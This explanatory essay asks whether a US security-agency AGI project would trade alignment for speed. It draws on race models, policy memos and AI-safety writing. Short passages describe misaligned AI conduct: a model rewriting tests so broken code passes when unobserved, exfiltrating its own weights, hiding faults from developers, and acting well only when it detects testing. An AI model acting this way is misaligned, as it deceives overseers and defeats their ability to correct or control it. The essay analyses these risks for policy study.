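# Would security agencies' mission to win put speed ahead of AI alignment?

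## The question and what it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. Private companies are trying to build it. Since 2024, several writers and officials in the United States have proposed that the government take charge of the effort, most likely through its military and intelligence agencies. These agencies exist to outpace adversaries, and people who are concerned about the risks of AGI disagree about how that mission would affect efforts to make it safe.

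Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness (June 2024), that no start-up can handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He thought a government project was the only sane option, because only a government can supply the security and chain of command the work needs. He also expected such a project by 2027 or 2028, whether or not anyone approved of it.

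Daniel Kokotajlo, who also once worked at OpenAI, expects the builders of AGI to keep it secret for some months, leaving a few dozen people to judge whether it can be trusted. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, he wrote that the most likely result is an AGI that does not share its makers' aims, while the small group in charge believes it does.

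The two positions partly overlap. Kokotajlo's scenario begins inside a company, whose leaders then bring in the White House. Aschenbrenner was not confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions competently, and he wanted the Senate to confirm its key officials. As a remedy, Aschenbrenner would put the hard decisions under a serious chain of command, while Kokotajlo would let outsiders examine the systems and criticize the people deciding.

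### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. Kokotajlo's requires a system at least as good as the best human specialist at every cognitive task. Most definitions would include a system that could replace an AI company's researchers, lawyers and accountants, and exclude one that could prove theorems but not manage a project.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. If a programmer tells a model to make software pass its tests, an aligned model fixes the software. A misaligned one might instead rewrite the tests so that the broken software passes, but only when it finds no sign of a reviewer.

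Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a study of how to make a government project less dangerous, gives the example of a model that copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to hardware outside the company before training has ended. Switching off the original would not affect the copy.

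Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance. The US military runs AI models on networks it rates "Impact Level 6". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that they hold information up to the secret level. Even an expert university researcher cannot study how a model behaves on these networks without a clearance.

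Compartmentalization goes further by dividing secret work so that even cleared staff see only what their own task requires. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Aschenbrenner points out that even the Vice President did not know of it. In an AGI project, an engineer with full clearance who worked on the data centre might never see the results of tests for deception.

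### Why alignment takes time, and how its failures hide

Nobody has a method that guarantees alignment. Researchers test a model, try to work out why it misbehaved, change the training and test again, and each round uses staff and computing that could have gone to the next, stronger model. Kokotajlo imagines a typical choice in which staff propose to redesign and retrain a system so that people can read its high-level reasoning. The redesign would be slow and expensive, would produce a less powerful system, and might not work. A manager who thinks the present model is probably fine could easily justify continuing with it.

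That manager may also have little evidence of a problem, because some faults are hard to detect. Kokotajlo distinguishes failures in which the system tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing the problem from failures in which it does not. A weak system that tried to hide a problem would often do it clumsily. But he argues that a single failure of the first kind can be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their computers. A fault can also go unnoticed without any deceit if the system behaves as intended in training but not when conditions change. For both reasons, good behaviour in testing is weaker evidence of alignment than it seems.

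Engineers in other fields deal with hidden faults by trial and error. Kokotajlo gives the example of SpaceX, which simulates each Starship rocket launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements. When the rocket blows up anyway, SpaceX corrects the simulation and tries again. AI developers have no equivalent laws that predict which goals a training process will produce. They may also be unable to learn from an accident and try again. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible.

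Nobody knows how much time alignment needs. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a statement by the AI company Anthropic that alignment could be anything from very easy to impossible. Hurrying does little harm if alignment is easy, and only stopping would help if nobody can solve it in the time available. The character of the institution matters most between those extremes, where a few more months of work would determine whether developers could still correct the system.

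### Three ways of putting speed first

To say that an institution would "subordinate alignment to speed" can mean three things, which call for different evidence.

Putting speed ahead of alignment can mean spending less on safety research, with fewer researchers, less computing time, and the better people assigned elsewhere. Managers make these decisions early, when they are under little pressure, and an outsider with access to budgets and staff lists could measure the effects.

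Putting speed ahead of alignment can also mean refusing to delay after a warning. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner describes a scenario in which alignment measurements look ambiguous and there are signs that the next generation of the system might go wrong. Waiting three months before the next training run would give more confidence, but then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Leaders could have spent heavily on alignment research, including on these measurements, and still decide not to wait.

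Putting speed ahead of alignment can also mean overruling the people who give a warning, or never hearing them. Leaders who overrule a warning decide that it is wrong, against the judgement of the staff who raised it, whereas leaders who refuse to delay accept that it may be right but think waiting is worse. In a large or secretive organization, the warning may never reach anyone who could act on it.

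Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards along similar lines. To deal with delay, she wants an emergency pause that both technical staff and leadership can trigger. She also wants a channel for dissent that has to resolve objections, not just record them, with a stand-in who speaks for the objector and keeps them anonymous.

An institution can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. An agency could fund alignment research generously and still refuse to move its deadline. Leaders willing to stop would carry on if the bad news stayed inside one security compartment and never reached them. A company might hear criticism from its staff and the press, and release the model anyway because a rival was about to release one.

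### The alternative to a state project

The question is whether security agencies would do worse than the realistic alternative, which is the present arrangement of several companies racing one another with investors and customers to satisfy. Any state project would compare badly with an ideal developer that had endless patience and no rivals, but no such developer is available.

The heads of AI companies already hold a good deal of unchecked authority. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares them to the American President, who alone can order a nuclear launch. They too make decisions as single individuals, and their decisions about releasing AI models could eventually harm millions of people. This comparison is awkward for both sides of the argument, because moving AGI from a chief executive to agencies under the President would transfer concentrated authority without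 dispersing it.

Companies are not as open as university science. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that the public usually hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and he expected this delay to grow. A fair comparison sets state secrecy against this partial commercial secrecy.

The state is also not necessarily more cautious than the companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September 2026 that President Trump had resisted calls for more government oversight, which put him at odds with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The bill, from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It was unlikely to pass Congress. Such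 a ban falls outside the comparison between a state project and a company race because it is meant to stop both from reaching superintelligence.

### Forms of state control

The state could direct AGI development through ownership, through contracts, or by forcing companies to merge.

Ownership covers anything from a small stake to full nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, argues from the American left for taking the companies over outright, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. President Trump has talked about a much milder option, government stakes whose proceeds might go to the public. OpenAI reportedly proposed handing over 5 per cent of the company, a stake valued at about $42.6 billion in press reports quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A holding of that size gives the government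 a financial interest in the company's success but does not by itself give any official the power to start or stop a training run.

Contracts can influence a company's work more than a minority stake does. Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with AI laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with the laboratories, cloud providers and government forming a joint venture that was in effect a national security project. A large customer can also ask for changes in how a model behaves. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) used records from a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military wanted "minimal refusal rates", meaning a model that seldom declines a request.

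A forced merger would put the leading developers under one command. Aschenbrenner expected them to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), after which a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a legal route through the Defense Production Act, under which the President can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. The government could use the Act to take up so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. This would be close to nationalization, though no shares would change hands. She notes that people dispute whether the Act could feasibly be used this way, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

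The best-known official proposal is closest to the contract form. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made it the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve. The Commission wrote that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, by which it meant systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It would also direct the Secretary of Defense to assign AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

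Both actions concern pace and scale, and neither deals with alignment research, testing, or who could call a halt. The omission shows what the commissioners thought worth specifying, but it doesn't prove that the resulting programme would neglect safety, because an advisory recommendation of a few lines leaves most things out. The analogy caught on in government. Gibbons recalls that in February 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

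### How things stand in December 2026

American security agencies' rhetoric goes well beyond their practice, which is mostly to buy models that companies train. In May 2026 the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) announced in its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft, would deploy their AI on its classified networks. By then, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal for AI tools.

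The department wants several suppliers, which is close to the opposite of one merged project. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the industry leader changes every month or even every week. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the remark and the reason for the change of policy. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department demanded that the models be available for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, the department designated the company a supply chain risk and began moving its classified work to other vendors, but it did not take control of the company's research.

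Government users do not even have the best AI tools on the market. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home as in four hours on government systems, where they could not build AI agents.

The state comes closest to having its own model through the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and much civilian science. The department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery, trains specialized models for fields such as materials and chemistry. It relies on frontier models from American industry for general reasoning, according to the department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Models Team*. In August the Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, a science model it is developing with the company Arcee. It intends to publish the model's weights.

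## How rivalry reduces the safety a front runner can afford

Precautions take time, and a developer with a rival close behind has little to spare. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI, using mathematics simple enough to work through by hand. The model separates the size of the front runner's lead from how much the competitors mind losing, and a state project could change both.

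### A race between two teams

Each team starts with a capability, a single number for how good it is at building AI. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

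Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, which would describe a team that preferred disaster to a rival's success.

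Suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the front runner leads by D. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect a payoff of s(1 − e), because the front runner's system works with probability s. Alternatively, it can undercut the front runner by choosing a safety level just below s − D. It then wins, and can expect a payoff of about s − D. Undercutting pays when

s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

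A front runner that chose more safety than D/e would therefore lose to a more reckless rival. It has no reason to choose less, because that would only raise the risk of disaster in a race it would win anyway. So it chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2, the outcome depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Front runner's safety (D/e) | Risk of disaster |
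|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Nobody can measure D or e for real countries, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also treats each unit of safety as a loss of exactly one unit of speed, although some alignment work makes a product better. The ratio still applies to real cases, because the same lead allows much more safety when competitors mind losing less.

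### What a mission to win would change

People who fear that a security agency's mission would put speed first are in effect claiming that its enmity, e, would be high. A company that loses to a competitor loses revenue and prestige, and its managers might put their enmity at 0.5. An agency that regards a Chinese AGI as a national catastrophe would have an e close to 1, or above it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who reasoned that way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

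A state project could also increase the lead, D, by pooling chips and researchers or by protecting its model weights from theft. It would be safer than a company only if the lead grew by a larger proportion than the enmity. For example, a company with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 can maintain safety of 0.4. A state project that increased the lead to 0.3 could maintain safety of 0.6 if enmity stayed the same, but only 0.4 if enmity rose to 0.75, and 0.3 if it rose to 1.

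The effect of rising enmity also depends on which team feels it. Armstrong and colleagues assign every team the same level of enmity, but the derivation above uses only the second team's, because the second team decides whether to undercut the front runner on safety. When capabilities are public and the highest score always wins, the front runner's own enmity has no effect on how much safety it chooses. If an American agency led such a race, its determination to win would reduce safety through its effect on Chinese leaders. A programme that openly sought military dominance would give them more reason to fear an American victory, and their fear would limit how much safety the Americans could choose without being overtaken. The front runner's own enmity does matter when the front runner does not know how far ahead it is, or when luck can decide the race, and both are likely in practice.

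The model is also limited by its assumption that every team knows how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. Leaders of a security agency can have modest enmity toward their rivals and still cut precautions because they wrongly believe alignment is easy. No value of e, the model's measure of enmity, represents that mistake.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what each team knows. The table applies their formulas to a race with an enmity of 1, in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2.

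| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners on safety. The exception is when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

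The three researchers were surprised to find that a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. If each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. If teams also know each other's strength, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close, which happens more often. When enmity is low, openness can be safer. The researchers suggested that teams might keep their capabilities secret where enmity is high, but added that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Hiding research from outside critics, as opposed to hiding who is ahead, has separate costs.

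### Luck, waiting and the dangerous laggard

In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. How much a higher score improves a state's chance of winning depends on the "decisiveness" of the race, m. As decisiveness grows without limit, their result approaches the original model's D/e. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so both sides stay careful.

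In the original model, evenly matched rivals have no lead, so they take no precautions. A similar calculation that includes luck gives each of them a safety level of 2/(m × e), up to 1. With decisiveness (m) of 10 and enmity (e) of 1, that is 0.2, which is still dangerous. Higher enmity did not make states safer in any version of the model that Emery-Xu and colleagues examined.

Luck also affects whether open knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In one set of simulations with enmity of 0.9, open knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, openness helped, because states that learned they were far behind stopped taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as the route to a technology becomes clear. In 2023 they warned that hype about language models might create needless risk, since experts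 thought human-level AI was decades away. But Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few say it has already arrived.

In two of their extensions, a race between states looks more dangerous. In the first, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, and both sides take fewer precautions because each benefits less from its own. In the second, a state that is less concerned about disasters leads a more cautious opponent to lower its safety standards. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this effect when a democracy races an autocracy.

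In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which states can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. They found that a longer lead is not always safer. A laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up, but a very hostile one that is fairly close behind cuts corners to gamble on winning. If that very hostile laggard draws level, the shared risk falls. An American project that opened a modest lead over a hostile China could therefore make the Chinese project more reckless. They also found that safety research can partly defeat itself, because making the most dangerous versions of a technology safer can tempt states that had been avoiding those versions to start using them.

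*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a more recent model of when a leader would pause voluntarily, taking up the September 2026 call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier". Two firms choose at each moment how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger grows as the best system moves further ahead of that research. In one pattern of play, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what is safe, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. It pauses because a disaster would end its own profits too. The follower never pauses while it is behind. Under some conditions, however, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race for ever.

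### The Manhattan Trap

These models describe how competitors behave once they are in a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether states should enter one at all. They accept, for the sake of argument, two premises of the case for racing.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts two premises should expect a race to superintelligence to bring three dangers. The first premise is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its capabilities would have to grow too quickly for other states to keep up, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second premise is that states understand this advantage and care above all about their own survival.

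The earliest risk is war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might hold back if it did not grasp the stakes, but then the United States would have nothing to race against. It might also hold back if it did not know how far the project had got, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. If it held back because it thought it could still win, it must be close behind, and the front runner would have no lead to use for safety work.

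If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it becomes both more likely and more harmful if the system can overpower the armed forces of great powers, because such a system would be hard to contain. Very rapid growth in its abilities would also leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a stronger one.

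The remaining danger is that, if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its enemies. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy, which the project was supposed to defend, would survive this.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which doesn't fit the argument in their text.) Each state therefore does best by doing what its rival does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each state does best by racing, whatever its rival does.

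The difference matters for inspections. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even weak verification might be enough. But the figures are invented, and different ones would change the answer. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates how bad the outcomes must be before pausing or racing serves a state's own interest.

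Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that cares about survival could still choose to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the government held back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as human extinction (an enmity of 1), it races. If the Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, the government would do better to hold back if its enmity were below about 0.44.

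The physicist Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it, so he called the contest a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either builds AGI. One reader replied that the real disagreement is over whether loss of control is more likely or worse than permanent authoritarian rule. People who fear authoritarian rule more have high enmity, and they can accept much of Tegmark's argument but still want to race.

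### Objections to the trap

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about several of the steps. James Fearon, one of the contributors, denies that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. He argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike in realistic conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. If he is right, the military premise fails, which removes the rival's best reason to attack but also the main reason to race.

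Karl Mueller's chapter makes Fearon's point less comforting. Leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, so they might attack a project that could never have disarmed them. The two sides could then run the risks of a race for an advantage that did not exist.

The premise that states are well informed looks even weaker. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but would also lead them to underestimate the danger of losing control. An agency might believe that superintelligence would bring a military advantage but not that humans could lose control of it. Katzke and Futerman show that such an agency would be inconsistent, but governments often are. The way out that Katzke and Futerman propose depends on each side seeing that the other understands the danger.

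Researchers also disagree about whether states could verify limits on AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so alike and so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but reply that a superintelligence project would stand apart from ordinary civilian AI and would need enormous data centres, which satellites and other intelligence methods could detect. They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing.

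Sarah Kreps disputes that speed is the problem. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states misjudge one another, and that a faster and more open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage answers that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is about war between states, and even if she is right, a faster race would leave alignment researchers less time.

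### Merging the Western projects

A state project might merge the American laboratories. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote that this would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

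In the race model, the benefit could be larger than this. A front runner has to stay ahead of every rival, so the tightest limit determines how much safety it can choose. Suppose an American company is 0.05 ahead of another American company with enmity of 0.5, and 0.2 ahead of a Chinese one with enmity of 0.8. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.1. A merger between the two American companies would remove that limit, leaving only the Chinese rival's limit of 0.25. Emil Michael described frequent changes of industry leader, which suggests that the gaps between American companies are small.

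The safety gained by merging could disappear if China responds. Forethought's note treats the American lead as the main influence on how hard the United States races. Pooling Western computing power should lengthen that lead, but a merger might also prompt China to centralize, try harder to steal the model weights, or obstruct the project by blockading Taiwan. In the example, the merged project would fall back to a safety level of 0.1 if its lead over China fell to 0.1 and Chinese enmity rose to 1.

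Hadshar and Davidson also warn that a merger could make a pause politically harder, even if it lengthened the lead. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would struggle to explain why it was stopping while China caught up. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for alignment work. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed the government would want to use its lead this way, when the Trump administration had shown little concern for alignment.

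Forethought says centralization might also slow the work down through bureaucracy and the loss of independent ideas. Some critics expect a very large effect and compare it with fusion power, where one reactor design took most of the public money for decades. Others attribute fusion's slow progress to its difficulty. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide because few people were working on a bomb before it began, whereas a merged AGI project would replace several well-funded competitors. A slowdown would give alignment researchers more time, but it would also shorten the lead over China unless China slowed down too.

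Forethought tentatively concluded that centralization would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought described the effect on racing with China as unclear.

### Whether there is a race to win

All these arguments depend on what China is doing. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They think it is far from clear that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and they don't see signs in China's public statements or behavior that it is trying to get there first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose work they cite, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain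 from competitive policies.

American conduct is also inconsistent. The government has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A state with enmity close to 1 would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could help it catch up.

This evidence is limited, because public statements would not reveal a secret Chinese programme and the chip sales may only show that commercial interests sometimes prevail over security officials. But a mistaken belief in a race can start one. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By the time it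 discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may similarly feel compelled to race in AI if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

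## How orders and performance measures carry the mission into AI programmes

The race models treat a state as a single decision-maker who picks a safety level. In an agency, thousands of people each make part of that choice when they schedule a test, grant a waiver or fund a project. Most of them follow orders, try to hit the targets their superiors check and protect their budgets, without ever weighing a Chinese victory against losing control of AI. A mission to win affects safety mainly by changing those orders, targets and budgets.

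An unusually explicit example is the six-page memorandum on AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent to commanders and senior officials on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He called military AI a race and told them to judge risks as if the country were at war. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

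### How the January memorandum would reach a tester

Suppose a company releases a new model, and a military tester finds that it sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The tester asks for six weeks to find out why.

The request conflicts with a deadline Hegseth set for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's AI programmes. He told the office to get the latest models into use within 30 days of public release. Six weeks of testing would miss that deadline even if it began on release day. Hegseth also made the 30-day schedule a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wanted more time would risk losing business to one that didn't.

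The delay would also show up in the figures that senior officials see. The Department of War memorandum set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each under a single leader, including one to build AI agents for battle management. The leaders demonstrate progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO reports how quickly the projects deploy, and ranks a longer list of AI projects "by speed and impact". None of the measures Hegseth named counts errors or failed tests. One of them, "mission impact", could reflect a failure, but probably only after it had affected a mission.

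A project leader who reports to the deputy secretary every month has career reasons to care about the ranking, even though Hegseth set no rule tying promotion to speed. Hegseth also told the CDAO to use its powers on behalf of "pace-pushing leaders". A leader who waits six weeks to check a model and finds nothing wrong has fallen behind for no visible gain, whereas a hidden fault in a deployed model may not be discovered until the leader responsible has changed jobs.

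Hegseth wanted future funding for AI tools to depend "principally" on the same measures: how much people use the tools and their mission impact. Nobody can use a model while testers hold it back. He also ordered a funding review for any military exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI.

If the tester's office insisted on the six weeks, the project leader could ask for a waiver. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" to, among other things, "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counted testing among the obstacles, though he could also have meant obstacles that hold up testing. The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. But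 a six-week check on a language model would probably rest on department policy alone, so the board could waive it.

The CDAO is unlikely to take the tester's side. Its *Organization* page lists "beating bureaucracy" as half of the office's mission. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the department moved it under the research and engineering chief. Its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets it work much more quickly. The department also has few people whose job is caution. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized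 posts by February 2026.

The department still moves more slowly than Hegseth wants. The official who complained to Vincent about slow government AI tools spoke months after the memorandum. The orders are better evidence of what the department's leaders reward than of what its staff do.

### What Hegseth meant by "alignment"

Hegseth used the noun "alignment" only once and never defined it. If he meant what AI researchers mean by it, he was telling staff to deploy models that might not reliably do what people intend, because he thought waiting was worse.

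The rest of the Department of War memorandum gives at least as much support to a more ordinary reading, in which Hegseth may simply have meant that staff should not wait for every office to agree. Elsewhere in the memorandum, "aligned" and "aligns" refer to agreement with the President's AI plan or with Hegseth's own orders, and the sentences around the disputed one concern how fast the organization learns and adopts new tools. He may instead have been thinking of the values companies train into their models, since he later rejected "ideological 'tuning'" and demanded models without usage restrictions that limit lawful military applications.

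The deadlines and the waiver board have the same effect whichever meaning he had in mind. Staff would no longer wait for certain offices to agree, including some where testers work.

A more serious limit on this evidence is that Hegseth was writing about models the department buys. By the time a model reaches a military network, its developer has tested it, and millions of people may have used it for a month. A fault would probably lead to a bad analysis or a wrong target, which can be deadly but does not amount to losing control of an AGI. Officials might take far more time over a system they thought could escape.

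A secret state project would also have no public release from which to count the 30 days, and no outside users to find faults before officials do. If its managers kept the same performance measures, a pause in training would hurt a project's ranking just as a pause in deployment does now. The memorandum is therefore good evidence of how the department's present leaders give up caution to save time when they adopt AI, but weaker evidence of how they would build it.

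### Memorandum 11

President Trump later gave the security agencies an order that covers safety in more detail. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, applies to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It directs them to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It also requires every AI technology they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms.

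| Term | Definition in Memorandum 11 | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions" | Testers can measure it, but only in conditions they think to test |
| Robustness | The ability "to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", even "outside intended operating conditions" | Rules out a system that works in training and fails when conditions change |
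| Steerability | The ability "to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives" | Comes closest to alignment |
| Controllability | The ability "to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to "take corrective action as needed" | Rules out loss of control |

These definitions cover much of what alignment researchers want. The reference to internal behaviour matters because a developer could satisfy a weaker rule by correcting only a model's outputs. But none of the four definitions mentions a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. Such a system could pass every reliability check and seem controllable until somebody tried to correct it.

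Trump told agencies to prioritize research on the technologies behind these properties, "in fulfillment of mission requirements", but specified no funding amount or deadline. He did set deadlines for some other safety work, giving agencies 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk. They had the same amount of time to speed up procurement. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board presumably cannot waive a presidential order, so Memorandum 11 gives testing some protection that it lacked in January.

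The assurance policy requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a company from switching off a tool in the middle of an operation. It also means that a company that discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model could not withdraw or retrain it until officials agreed, and they would be deciding under whatever pressure the mission put on them.

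Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, read the order fairly favourably in separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations, published as *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the order treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements". He reads it as requiring agencies to test a system before deployment, monitor it while it runs, and be able to cut it off when it goes wrong. He adds that the standard depends on the means to verify it, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation and write the main provisions into law.

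Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy under President Biden, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He approves of making commanders answerable for how they use AI, but he has doubts about enforcement because he thinks the administration has behaved as though nothing constrains executive power.

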